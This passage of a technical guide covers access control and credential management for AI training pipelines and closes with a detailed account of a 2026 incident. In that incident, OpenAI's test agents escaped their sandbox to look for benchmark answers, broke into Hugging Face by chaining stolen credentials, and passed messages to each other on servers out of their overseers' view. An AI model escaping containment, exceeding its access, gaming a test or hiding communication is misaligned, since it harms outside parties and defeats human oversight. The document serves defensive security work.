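An average can also hide the worst case. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022), a paper on generating cloud security policies, considers two attackers: one who steals accounts at random, and one who knows all the permissions and picks the accounts that give the most access. In the six-account design, the second attacker would reach 27 of the 33 by stealing the training account, then all 33 by adding the evaluation account. Anyone defending against a capable and patient attacker should therefore check the most that any single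 account can reach and the most that any pair can reach, as well as L.

The first calculation covers only copying. A second should use the edges that allow writing, with values for the harm that alteration would do. The crawl no longer has a low value in this version. If poisoning the cleaned text would do harm worth 9, a parser that writes straight into the cleaned store adds 0.9 a year, more than the total for copying. The developer could instead have the parser write plain text to a holding area, and have a separate filter job, which never opens a PDF, move acceptable documents into the cleaned store. Anything an attacker planted through the parser would then still have to pass the filters, which is a good reason to create a seventh account for the filter job.

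Taipale and Lainio tested their method on records of calls between the 32 programs of the Train-Ticket booking application. They sorted the programs into up to six groups, each with its own issuer of credentials. On a fast local network, groups chosen only to keep delays low reduced the expected loss by about 12% compared with a single group. Groups chosen with theft risk in mind reduced it by 31% or 36%, depending on how much delay they allowed. The theft probabilities were synthetic, so the percentages don't carry over to a training pipeline, but the comparison suggests that where the boundaries are matters at least as much as having them. The gains were smaller than in the six-account example partly because the programs already had separate credentials.

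### Why the training account stays broad

The training account reaches 27 of the 33 and accounts for over a third of the remaining expected loss, but it is hard to split further because a training job processes documents in batches drawn from many sources and has to read each batch in full. The job also writes the weights and must read them back whenever it resumes from a checkpoint. A separate loading program could feed it one batch at a time, but a thief with access to the training job could save the batches as they arrived.

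The weights are as sensitive as the whole training mix. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that only people authorised to see every document in a fine-tuned model's training data may use the model. A commercial chatbot can't apply this rule to its customers. But the weights may reveal pieces of conversations even though the export account never opens one, so the value of the weights in the calculation should include that risk.

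Dividing training by phase can even increase the risk. Suppose one account handles pretraining and reaches the crawl, the licensed text and the weights, totaling 14. Another handles later training and reaches the conversations, the labels and the weights, totaling 23. If each has a 1% chance of theft, the two contribute 0.37 a year, compared with 0.27 for the single account, because a thief now has two ways to reach the weights. The split helps only if it also reduces exposure. If each phase runs for half the year and its account is disabled the rest of the time, the chance of theft for each might fall to 0.5%, which would reduce their combined contribution to about 0.19.

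Three measures narrow the account without keeping data from the job that needs it.

The developer can give each run its own identity, with access only to what that run uses. If one run in four needs user conversations, the average reach falls from 27 to 21. Google Cloud describes a suitable arrangement called a token broker, in which one small program may request short-lived tokens for other accounts and gives each job a token for the account it needs. The platform can also restrict a token to particular storage locations. The broker can reach everything its accounts can, so it shouldn't run researchers' code or share a machine with anything that does.

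Each run can read from a snapshot, a frozen copy of the data mix it will train on, instead of from the live stores. A thief who steals the run's read-only credentials for the snapshot can copy the data but can't poison the sources for later runs. The snapshot also lets investigators see exactly what the model trained on. Snapshots take up storage, and the developer has to delete them on schedule, or they will preserve conversations that users have asked it to erase.

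Finally, a run needs write access only to its own checkpoint location, so that it can damage its own work but not another run's. A small checkpoint service can also protect the run's earlier checkpoints by accepting new files and refusing to overwrite old ones. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google recommend such narrow interfaces over general access to a machine in their chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, partly because the logs are more useful. An investigator can learn more from "saved checkpoint 4,000" than from "opened a session".

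### Where to draw the lines

The most natural way to divide accounts is by pipeline stage. Programs in different stages need different permissions, and these differences grow over time. Google Cloud warns that a shared account accumulates the permissions of every application using it. Default accounts can also give programs more access than they need. Some Google services create one automatically and may let it change almost everything in a project. A new job can then get that broad access because nobody chose an account for it.

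Within a stage, accounts should next be divided by sensitivity label. The labelling account in the example reaches 13 because it reads user conversations. If the classifier that sorts web pages by topic used the same account, a bug in a routine job would expose the company's most private data. The web classifier should therefore have an account that can't open anything with a disclosure label of 3. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, similarly recommends separate roles for handling sensitive data.

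Permissions to read and write the same data should go to separate accounts where the work allows it. Snowflake recommends read-only and write-only roles, each covering the data for a single operation. A thief who steals one credential can then copy the data or poison it, but not both. A crawler only needs to add files, so its account doesn't need permission to read, overwrite or delete them. Many jobs read from one place and write to another, and these can use one account with read permission on the source and write permission on the destination. Splitting those permissions between two accounts would add little, since a thief who broke into the program would have both. Read-only access can still be dangerous. On Kubernetes, for example, permission to list secrets reveals their contents.

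The last boundary is between environments, such as the one where researchers experiment and the one where the final model trains. Barrett and colleagues recommend a separate test environment with its own credentials, so that a mistake in a test can't overwrite production data. Researchers install unfamiliar packages and paste keys into notebooks, so their accounts are among the more exposed. The split works only if the data differs too, because a test environment with a full copy of the user conversations gives access to the same conversations as production, usually with weaker protection.

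Programs with separate accounts also need separate places to run. If the parser and the training job share a machine, an attacker who breaks out of the parser may be able to collect the training token, so the graph needs an edge between the two programs. Kubernetes guidance recommends keeping powerful programs off machines that run untrusted or publicly exposed ones, and treating boundaries inside a namespace as weak. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks over security concerns and was then moving work that runs model-generated or untrusted code into stronger sandboxes, which limit what a program can touch.

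### What extra accounts cost

Each additional account is another that someone may forget to close. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a service account that someone creates for a project, gives access to a customer database and then abandons. The account remains a permanent, unmonitored path to personal data. The personnel department usually notices when someone leaves a company, but a labelling project can end without anyone leaving, so its account is easier to overlook. If the abandoned account has the same access as the labelling account in the example, it adds 0.13 to the expected loss every year even though it is no longer used.

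Giving each account an owner, an expiry date and a regular review prevents most of this. Google Cloud suggests disabling an unused account for a while before deleting it, in case some job still depends on it. Reusing names also needs care, because a new Kubernetes user with a deleted user's name can inherit all of the old permissions, whereas a new Google Cloud service account with a deleted account's name gets none.

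More accounts don't guarantee more separation. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) tracked the accounts in a large Azure tenant, one organisation's section of Microsoft's cloud. When new accounts first appeared, 98.8% had the same permission profile as an account that was there at the start. The profiles record roles and the level at which they apply, but not the particular resources, so two accounts with the same profile may still have access to different data. Even so, an administrator who creates an account by copying an old one's permissions may add a name to the log without reducing what any account can access.

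Parisel also found accounts whose permissions moved repeatedly between low and high levels. A reviewer who checks such an account when its permissions are low would rate it as harmless and read-only. Reviewers should instead judge its reach by the highest permission level it regularly returns to.

A boundary can also block a researcher's legitimate request, and the error message may not explain why. Barrett and colleagues note that detailed explanations would help an attacker work out the rules, while vague ones send people to the support team. They also warn that engineers without an adequate place to test will test in production. A developer can avoid many refusals by granting research access by label instead of by dataset. For example, trial runs might be allowed to read any text with a disclosure label of 1 or 2. Researchers could then try a new source of mathematics without a request,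 but would still need one for conversations. When access requires a request, limited and temporary permissions are one option. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes an internal OpenAI tool called AccessManager that grants them to researchers.

When ordinary permissions are too tight, people fall back on emergency access. Barrett and colleagues call this breakglass and consider it necessary because a faulty update could lock everyone out. But an emergency permission creates an edge to nearly everything. In the example, five engineers who each had permanent emergency access and a 1% chance of losing their credentials would add 5 × 0.01 × 33 = 1.65 to the expected loss, more than twice the total for all six service accounts.

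Barrett and colleagues recommend monitoring every use of emergency access, testing it regularly, and restricting it to the team that keeps the systems running. They also treat repeated use as a sign that a normal tool is missing. If engineers use emergency access every Friday to restart a stuck labelling job, the developer should build a button that only restarts that job.

### When to stop splitting

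One way to judge a boundary is to imagine removing it. Merge two accounts, give the combined account everything either one could reach, and recalculate. In the example, four possible mergers give very different results:

| Merger | Combined reach | Change in expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest and parser | 1 | almost none |
| Evaluation and export | 16 | +0.06 |
| Labelling and training | 27 | +0.14 |
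| Parser and export | 11 | +1.00 |

If the staff time and failed jobs from running an extra account are equivalent to 0.1 a year, the boundary between the parser and the export job is well worth keeping, and the one between labelling and training is barely worth keeping. Ingest and the parser could share an account with hardly any effect on theft, although separate names in the log would still help an investigator. Separation of duties is a reason to keep evaluation and export apart, even though the effect on copying, as measured by L, might suggest merging them.

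Six programs can share accounts in only 203 ways, so a short script can score every arrangement. Larger systems are harder. Taipale and Lainio prove that a general version of the problem, which also covers how accounts issue each other credentials, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A developer with hundreds of jobs would do better to start with a few accounts per stage and repeatedly split whichever account contributes most to L, stopping when the next split would reduce L by less than the cost of running it.

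Published experiments don't settle where that point lies. Taipale and Lainio tested no more than six groups, and their main test selected six, so the best number may have been higher. They also counted the delay from calls between groups, but not the work of managing each group. The delay ranged from 0.03 to about 16 milliseconds per call, which hardly matters to a training run that lasts for weeks. The administrator's time matters much more and will differ between companies.

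Splitting service accounts also does not reduce the reach of the system that issues their tokens, which stays at 33 whether there are six accounts or sixty. If that system had a 1% yearly chance of compromise, it would add 0.33 to the expected loss, more than the training account does.

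## Issuing, storing and expiring credentials

The expected-loss formula holds the chance of theft fixed, but a developer can change it. That chance depends largely on how each job gets its credential, where copies end up and how long they keep working. For example, a training job that has to read a snapshot of its data from cloud storage can log in with a static key, a key from a secrets store, or a workload identity.

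### Three ways for a training job to log in

An engineer creates a static key in the cloud provider's console and pastes it into the job's settings, often as an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). The job uses the key to sign each request. The storage service checks the permissions of the account that owns the key, but by default it doesn't check which program sent the request or from where. A thief who copies the key can therefore read the snapshot from any computer until someone revokes the key. There may be many copies to find, because keys also end up in engineers' notes, old versions of the code, backups and error logs.

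Attackers look for credentials in environment variables. *React2Keys*, an investigation published by the security company CloudSEK in November 2026, describes an attacker who automatically collected environment variables, database credentials and authentication tokens from exposed servers.

The engineer can save the key in a secrets store instead of in the settings. When the job starts, it logs in to the store and requests the key. The store checks that the job is allowed to have the key, records the request and returns the key, which the job holds in memory. An attacker who copies the code or the settings no longer gets the key, but one who breaks into the running job can still read it from memory. If the key is static, it will keep working elsewhere after the job ends.

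The job also needs a credential for the store. If that credential is too broad, the store makes a theft worse, because it holds every secret in one place. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes a case from the React2Keys campaign in which the attacker used a single credential for a secrets manager's gateway to steal everything in the vault. Each job should have its own credential for the store, limited to the secrets it uses.

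Two open standards cover most of how workload identity works. OpenID Connect, originally designed to let people log in to one website with an account from another, defines the signed token. SPIFFE defines how to name a running program and how the program can obtain its identity without presenting a secret first. A login goes roughly like this:

1. An identity service on the machine examines the job from outside. It asks the operating system or the scheduler for facts that the job can't choose for itself, such as its service account and the program image it is running.
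2. An issuer writes a token containing the job's name, the service the token is for (its audience) and an expiry time. It signs the token with its private signing key.
3. The job sends the token to the storage service. On many clouds it first exchanges the token for one of the provider's own.
4. The storage service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which can verify signatures but not make them. It then checks the audience and the expiry time, and looks up what the named job may read.

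The job's code and settings contain no key to steal. Someone who finds a token in a log can use it only until it expires, and only with the service named in it. SPIFFE also allows a certificate in place of a token. The job must then prove in each connection that it holds the matching private key, so a stolen copy of the certificate is useless on its own.

Workload identity gives little protection against a thief who can run code inside the job, because the identity service can't distinguish the thief's requests from the job's. IntelFusions reports that the React2Keys attacker pulled temporary Amazon credentials and Azure identity tokens out of running programs. A parser with an exploitable bug therefore needs an account with narrow permissions, however it logs in.

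### How much expiry helps

If a credential is equally likely to be stolen at any moment in its life, the thief can use it for half of that life on average. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day key, about 2,000 times as long. In practice, jobs renew their tokens before they expire, which gives the thief slightly more time. If a job replaces its one-hour token after 48 minutes, the token is on average 24 minutes old when stolen and has 36 minutes left.

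A thief can do serious harm with a stolen credential even if it expires in half an hour. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under a minute. Expiry is more useful against thieves who find a credential long after it was issued, for example in an old backup.

An intruder who controls a training job can keep renewing its tokens for as long as the intrusion lasts. A 47-day run like Olmo 3's would need more than 1,100 one-hour tokens, and an intruder in the job could collect all of them.

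Expiry gives no protection once an attacker has the signing key, as the intruder at Hugging Face did in July 2026, because the attacker can forge tokens with any expiry time. Some developers keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens but never releases the key. An attacker who breaks into the issuer can still use the module to sign tokens, but only until staff shut them out. Staff should still replace the key afterwards, because the attacker may have signed tokens dated for later use.

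Very short lifetimes also make training more fragile. A job that renews its one-hour token after 48 minutes can survive any issuer outage shorter than 12 minutes. If it uses five-minute tokens and renews them after four minutes, an outage longer than one minute can stop the job and leave a thousand processors idle.

### Live keys in training data

Some of the credentials in a pipeline arrive with the data. In mid-2026 Truffle Security, which makes the credential scanner TruffleHog, searched the public datasets on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 of them, as Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*.

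The team copied about 815,000 dataset repositories and converted their tables, archives and binary files into plain text, 7.6 petabytes in all. TruffleHog searched for strings that resembled credentials and tested the matches with the services that had issued them. A credential counted as live if the service accepted it. To judge what a credential gave access to, the team looked only at metadata, such as the size of a database, and read none of the stored data. Processing finished without errors for about 670,000 of the repositories, so the true number of live credentials may be higher.

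| Type of credential | Live | What they opened |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers' keys | 11,496 | Use of models at the owner's expense |
| Database logins | 8,594 | 3.5 terabytes of data, including one database of 618 gigabytes |
| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Amazon cloud keys | 3,343 | Various; 907 could list storage locations |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | 237 could write and 70 could administer an organisation |
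| GitHub tokens | 349 | 223 could change the code in repositories |

These six types make up only about 15% of the total, and many of the databases looked like tutorials or side projects, so the total is a poor guide to how many of the leaks were serious. Some clearly were, including one credential that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which Ayrey estimates covered 3.7% of the world's population. For anyone training a model, the 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access may be the most worrying, because a thief could use one to poison a dataset that other developers download.

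Most of the keys had leaked somewhere else first. Developers often write keys directly into web forms and scripts, as The Stack's *Teaching bad habits* explains, and crawlers collect the pages. Truffle Security's earlier scan, *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data*, found 11,908 live secrets in one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Other keys come from public code or from conversations with chatbots. One key for Infura, a blockchain service, has spread to 1,131 datasets since someone pasted it into ChatGPT and the conversation ended up in a public collection of chat logs.

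This kind of copying is common because every filtered or remixed version of a collection carries the same keys as the original. Ayrey found 44% of the live credentials in more than one dataset. The Dolma family, which includes Olmo 3's training data, contained 28,110 live credentials. The Olmo team had searched its academic PDFs for login details, but keys also reached the Dolma 3 web data from a large collection of source code.

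Publishers sometimes leak their own keys too. Of the Hugging Face tokens the team could trace, about 700 came from someone else's data and 63 belonged to the dataset's publishers, often because they had accidentally uploaded a notebook or cache file.

A one-hour token would have expired long before anyone published the dataset containing it. Nearly everything the scan found must therefore have been a static key or another very long-lived credential, and short-lived tokens would have prevented most of the problem.

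A developer can't make the outsiders whose data it collects use short-lived tokens, so it has to scan incoming data for credentials. A key that still works adds edges to the reach graph, because every account that can read the dataset can also reach whatever the key opens. That may include the developer's own systems, if one of its engineers pasted a key into a chatbot. The model might also memorise a key and repeat it to a customer. The scan should run on arrival, before any other job can read the data.

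The developer can replace anything that looks like a key with a placeholder, though this will damage some harmless strings in example code. It doesn't have to test whether each key works, which would mean logging in to strangers' accounts. If a match turns out to be one of the developer's own keys, someone needs to revoke it. The scanner's log should record a fingerprint of each match instead of the key itself, so that anyone who steals the log doesn't get the keys.

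A second scan, just before release, catches keys that the developer's own staff and programs have added since the first. Scanning after release is too late, because other people start copying the dataset immediately. Truffle Security's *TruffleHog Partners with Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* describes how Hugging Face scans every upload and emails the user if it finds a live secret, but Ayrey says many owners never act on the warning. Deleting the key from one dataset doesn't help much, because it still works for anyone who has another copy until the owner revokes it.

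### How quickly thieves use what they steal

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks how long the group that first breaks into a network takes to hand its access to a second group. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). This figure covers only cases that Mandiant investigated and doesn't measure how fast anyone copies data, but it suggests that many thieves no longer leave stolen access unused for long.

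If a thief waits for a time d before using a credential with lifetime T, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/T, or zero once d exceeds T.

| Delay before use | One-hour token still works | 90-day key still works |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 99.6% |
| 30 days | 0% | 67% |

One-hour tokens would have been an excellent defence against a thief who took eight hours to use them, but they are almost no defence against one who takes 22 seconds. Even a five-minute token, stolen at a random point in its life, has a 93% chance of still working 22 seconds later. Slow attackers pose a different problem, because they can keep renewing their tokens. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes espionage groups that try to stay in a network undetected for as long as possible.

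Attackers have recently been stealing credentials faster, partly because they use AI agents. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and then given an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. The resulting agent stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). It fixed its own technical problems and changed its internet addresses without an operator. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes that Google didn't give an exact count or say what happened to the credentials afterwards.

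Google published that case in its September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) and said it hadn't seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack pipeline. It titled its next report, published in November, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

The React2Keys campaign ran the same month, from 9 to 19 November, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations*. CloudSEK counted more than 50,000 stolen credentials from over 19,000 victims, or three or four credentials a minute. The attacker's software checked public logs of new website certificates every three minutes, so it could find a new server within minutes of it going online. It broke in through a known flaw in React, a widely used set of web-programming tools.

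The software estimated the value of each stolen secret and tested the most valuable ones first. It also used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 1 December that the victims had paid for most of the operation. CloudSEK's figures come from the attacker's files, including a log of 1.9 million lines. They are good evidence of what the attacker took, but don't show how much of it anyone used.

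Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes a similar operation that used the same flaw to steal credentials from at least 766 machines. In another similar case, The DFIR Report examined an exposed server whose operator had used the coding agent Claude Code to troubleshoot and refine a system for collecting stolen data.

Thieves can also run up large bills before anyone notices. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports on a case from Mandiant and Google in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to language models in under eight hours. Some victims faced charges of over $100,000 in a day. The investigators recommend spending caps and quotas, which work however quickly the thief acts.

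A limit on read speed would suit a training job well, because the job reads its data slowly. At about four bytes per token, a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens is roughly 24 terabytes, and reading it once over 47 days takes an average of about 6 megabytes a second. If the storage service limited the job's account to 20 megabytes a second, the job could still read at more than three times its average rate, but a thief would need about two weeks to copy the whole mix. The limit has to apply to the account, because a thief could get around a limit on each access token by renewing the token. Checkpoints need a separate, higher limit because the job has to load them quickly after a failure.

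### Rotating and revoking credentials

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, and revocation makes the old one stop working. In a planned rotation, revocation comes last, so that no job loses access halfway through:

1. Create the new credential while the old one still works.
2. Put the new one in the secrets store.
3. Move the jobs over, starting with one that can safely fail.
4. Watch the access log until nothing uses the old credential.
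5. Disable the old credential, wait in case something breaks, then delete it.

Staff can find forgotten jobs that depend on a credential by watching the access log, but only if they watch it for long enough. An evaluation that runs once a month may not appear in a week of logs. Some databases accept only one password per account. For these, the administrator can keep two accounts with the same permissions, change the password on the idle one, and then switch the jobs to it.

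Replacing a key often disrupts a long training run, because the run reads its key once, at the start, and holds it in memory for weeks. When someone disables the old key, the run stops. The job should reload its key regularly and, if the storage service refuses a request, fetch the current key and retry before failing. If it also keeps a few minutes' worth of data in memory, the processors can keep working during the switch. If older code can't reload a key, staff can stop the run just after it saves a checkpoint and restart it with the new key, which loses only the time needed to restart.

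After a credential theft, staff should first shut the thief out of the affected machine or take it offline, because anyone still inside can read the replacement credentials as they arrive. They should then replace the credentials that give access to others, beginning with the signing key and the logins to the secrets store. If staff replaced the stored keys first, a thief who could still read the store would collect the new ones.

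Staff should disable a stolen credential immediately, even if this makes jobs fail, because a run can resume from its last checkpoint but a stolen copy of the weights can't be taken back.

Credentials that a thief has already copied will keep working after the owners fix the flaw that let the thief in. The React2Keys attacker also added its own login key to the servers so it could return after the owners fixed the flaw. In one case that Sugue describes, the attacker repeatedly created service accounts and deleted them soon afterwards. Staff therefore need to search for accounts, keys and permissions that appeared during the intrusion, including ones that no longer exist.

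Signed tokens are harder to revoke than keys. The storage service checks the signature without contacting the issuer, so a token usually stays valid until it expires even if the issuer has stopped renewing it. The fastest way to block a stolen token is to remove the account's permissions at the storage service, but this also cuts off the training job. If the run is worth saving, staff can set up a new account with the same permissions and restart the job under it on clean machines, while the old account stays without permissions.

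Old and new signing keys also need to overlap. In a planned change, the issuer publishes the new public key alongside the old one and waits until every service has fetched it. Then it starts signing with the new private key, and one token lifetime later it withdraws the old public key. If services cache public keys for a day and tokens last an hour, the change takes about 25 hours.

If a thief has the signing key, the developer can't wait that long. It has to withdraw the old public key immediately, which invalidates every token and forces every job to request a new one. Any service that still has a copy of the old public key will keep accepting forged tokens until it refreshes, which can take up to a day in this example. The developer therefore needs a way to make every service refresh immediately, and can test it with a revocation drill.

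## What stolen credentials opened at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Fireworks in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They got in through software flaws, but most of what they gained afterwards came from credentials they found. Both companies later published accounts detailed enough to trace the agents from one credential to the next and estimate what narrower credentials would have given them.

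The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test ran in an isolated environment, without some of the usual safeguards, so that staff could measure the models' full ability. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They got past the isolation, reached the internet on 8 July and guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. No person directed the individual steps. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

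Hugging Face published its timeline of the intrusion on 27 July. The fullest commentary, Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), quotes the timeline credential by credential. Delinea sells credential management software, so it has a commercial reason to focus on credentials, but the steps it lists come from Hugging Face. A shorter summary is noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

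### From one worker to several clusters

The table lists the main credentials in roughly the order the agents obtained them. The last column is an inference from what each credential was for, because nobody has rerun the break-in with narrower ones.

| Credential | Purpose | What it opened | What a narrower one would have opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 leaked user tokens | Users' own uploads and downloads | The users' accounts, with permission to publish datasets | Downloads only |
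| Database password | The workers' record-keeping | The workers' internal database | Records about one dataset |
| Worker's dataset credential | Reading datasets to process them | Private datasets | The agents' own upload |
| Storage driver's token | Attaching disks to jobs | Permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster | Disks |
| Secret holding 136 keys | Supplying keys to production programs | All 136 keys | One program's keys |
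| VPN key | Adding build machines to the private network | 181 additions, mostly from outside the company | One machine, or none |
| Connector credential | Reaching clusters through a gateway | Administrator rights on several clusters | One cluster, with limited rights |
| Signing key | Issuing identity tokens | Valid tokens on demand | Tokens for one service |

The user tokens had leaked in a public dataset, like many of the keys in Ayrey's scan. An agent found them on 10 July, checked that they gave write access to the platform and shared them with other agents.

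The agents then uploaded datasets for Hugging Face's workers to process. Like the parser in the six-program example, these workers open files that strangers wrote. Early on 11 July, a flaw in the processing software exposed a worker's environment variables, including cloud keys and a static database password, before the agents had run any code on the workers. Later that day, another flaw let them run commands on a worker, and they eventually did so on 41 workers.

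At 19:59 an agent logged in to the workers' database with the static password. Hugging Face found that the agent had read from the database but changed nothing, and the network records showed no bulk copying. Workload identity would have kept the password out of the environment variables, so the morning's disclosure wouldn't have exposed it. It would have made little difference by the evening, because the agents could then run code inside a worker.

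The workers' credentials also gave access to private datasets. According to OpenAI, one agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. A worker has to read private datasets to process them, but it doesn't need access to all of them at once. If each job had received a token for only the dataset it was processing, the agents would have obtained a token for the dataset they had uploaded.

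The agents next targeted the machines that the workers ran on, which Kubernetes calls nodes. They obtained 24-hour tokens for the storage driver, a program that attaches disks to jobs. Hugging Face had allowed the driver's account to start programs anywhere in the cluster, and no rule prevented those programs from taking full control of their node. An agent had started one such program by 19:53 and went on to run self-restarting programs on eleven nodes. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that deleting these programs would not have been enough to remove the intruder, because they restarted themselves.

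Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agent read the cluster's secrets. In Kubernetes, one secret can hold many keys, and permission to read the secret covers all of them. One production secret held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote, in a passage quoted by Delinea, that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." If Hugging Face had given each program its own secret and let the program's account read only that secret, a stolen account would have exposed far fewer keys. An agent in control of a node could still have collected the secrets of every program running there, so the benefit would also have depended on which programs shared a node.

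The agents did much of the damage with two of the 136 keys. One was for the company's VPN, a private network that joins approved machines over the internet. Hugging Face used this key to add the machines that automatically test and package new code. The agents used it 181 times, mostly from a rented sandbox outside the company, and each device they added could reach the internal build systems. A single-use key, or one that worked only from the build machines' addresses, would have stopped nearly all of this.

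The other key belonged to a connector, a gateway through which staff and programs reach the clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector the same credential for every cluster, so in the reach graph this account had an edge to each of them. It had also placed the credential in system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group with unlimited permissions. At 22:43 an agent used the credential to gain administrator rights on two clusters within one second. noze argues that this configuration mistake helped the agents more at that moment than all the unknown software flaws they used, although they needed some of those flaws to get to the credential.

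The agents also found a signing key among the secrets and began issuing their own identity tokens. Another key gave them access to source code, and they downloaded four private repositories. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The shared credentials also made the clean-up larger. Hugging Face replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. It also moved its remaining programs to workload identity and shut down the connector to rebuild it. Delinea argues that when systems share long-lived credentials, nobody can prove which ones a thief did not touch. Separate credentials would probably have reduced this work, but a cautious company would still replace a good deal after an intruder had controlled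 its machines.

It was also difficult to find out what the agents had taken. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned only "several credentials". The agents had disguised much of the stolen data, and the first automated search of the captured traffic recovered about a quarter of the secrets that a later search found. Some of the stolen keys were still in public links more than two months after the attack, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had revoked those keys in July, so they no longer worked.

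### An agent that the cluster refused

An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a different worker and obtained the temporary credential of the node that worker ran on. The cluster accepted the credential and let the agent read the entries for that node and worker, but rejected its requests for broader lists and for the cluster's secrets. The node's permissions were limited because a node doesn't need to read every secret.

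The research model's agents also obtained a node credential, and they got much further by using it to get tokens for the storage driver, which had far broader permissions. A review of the node's own permissions would have missed this path, as in the six-program example.

Access controls blocked the agents in several other places. Delinea counts 84 refused operations against the credential store and the cluster's keys. The cloud provider refused every request to change cloud resources, but the agents had marked these requests as dry runs and were probably testing what the credential allowed. The production database behind Hugging Face's main site accepted connections only over a private link from approved addresses, and the agents never reached it. Execution rules also stopped them from taking over the system that builds and tests code.

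None of these refusals depended on anyone noticing the attack in time. Hugging Face's monitoring software connected the warning signs correctly but didn't raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team. The permissions limited the damage until staff identified the vulnerable software and cut off the agents' access, which ended the break-in.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two companies disagree about how much access the agents gained to the clusters. Hugging Face reports in its timeline that the agents gained administrator rights on two clusters within a second and reached most of the others that trusted the same credential. OpenAI reports that they listed about 54 clusters and gained what it calls administrator-equivalent access to one of them, for reading only. It also reports that agents started programs in other connected clusters, including one program with full control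 of the machine it ran on. Part of the difference may be that one company counted the rights the agents held and the other counted the rights they used.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also differ on how the forged tokens were used. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw them used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI describes an agent using one to download a 731-megabyte private file from another user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a separate set of security tasks whose solutions the agents wanted.

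According to noze's summary, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI says agents changed a private repository, proposed the change for review and triggered an automated build, and that the proposal was then closed and its branch deleted. According to both accounts, nothing from the agents reached a published product, so Hugging Face may have meant that no changes remained.

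Hugging Face and OpenAI each had better evidence about a different part of the attack. Hugging Face had the logs of its own clusters, while OpenAI's report came later and drew on records of what its agents had done. A defender estimating the damage would do well to rely on Hugging Face's account of the clusters and OpenAI's account of the downloaded file, which in both cases is the account that describes the more serious damage.

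### One package-server credential at OpenAI

Before the agents reached Hugging Face, they misused a shared credential at OpenAI. Research jobs there were supposed to download software packages from an internal server running Artifactory instead of from the internet, and many logged in with the same credential by design.

The credential let agents upload files to the server as well as download them. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board where agents in separate runs exchanged requests, commands and, later, stolen credentials, including the 14 Hugging Face tokens. OpenAI says the agents built this first message board with the credential it had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A read-only credential would have prevented them from leaving notes. With separate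 accounts, staff could at least have seen which jobs were leaving them.

On 26 June, agents found a flaw in the server that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. They created administrator accounts for themselves and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server. Giving each job its own account wouldn't have prevented this, because the flaw would presumably have worked from any ordinary account.

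A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server and took it down. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

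Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the parts of the server that contained the flaw and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. The security tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent used the rebuilt server to reach the internet.

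The fix closed the route agents had used to become administrators, but they could get out without administrator access. They could still reach the server, which was still connected to the internet, and they found another previously unknown flaw. They also built a new message board out of folder names. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood that agents were communicating with one another, so they had no particular reason to look for a new message board.

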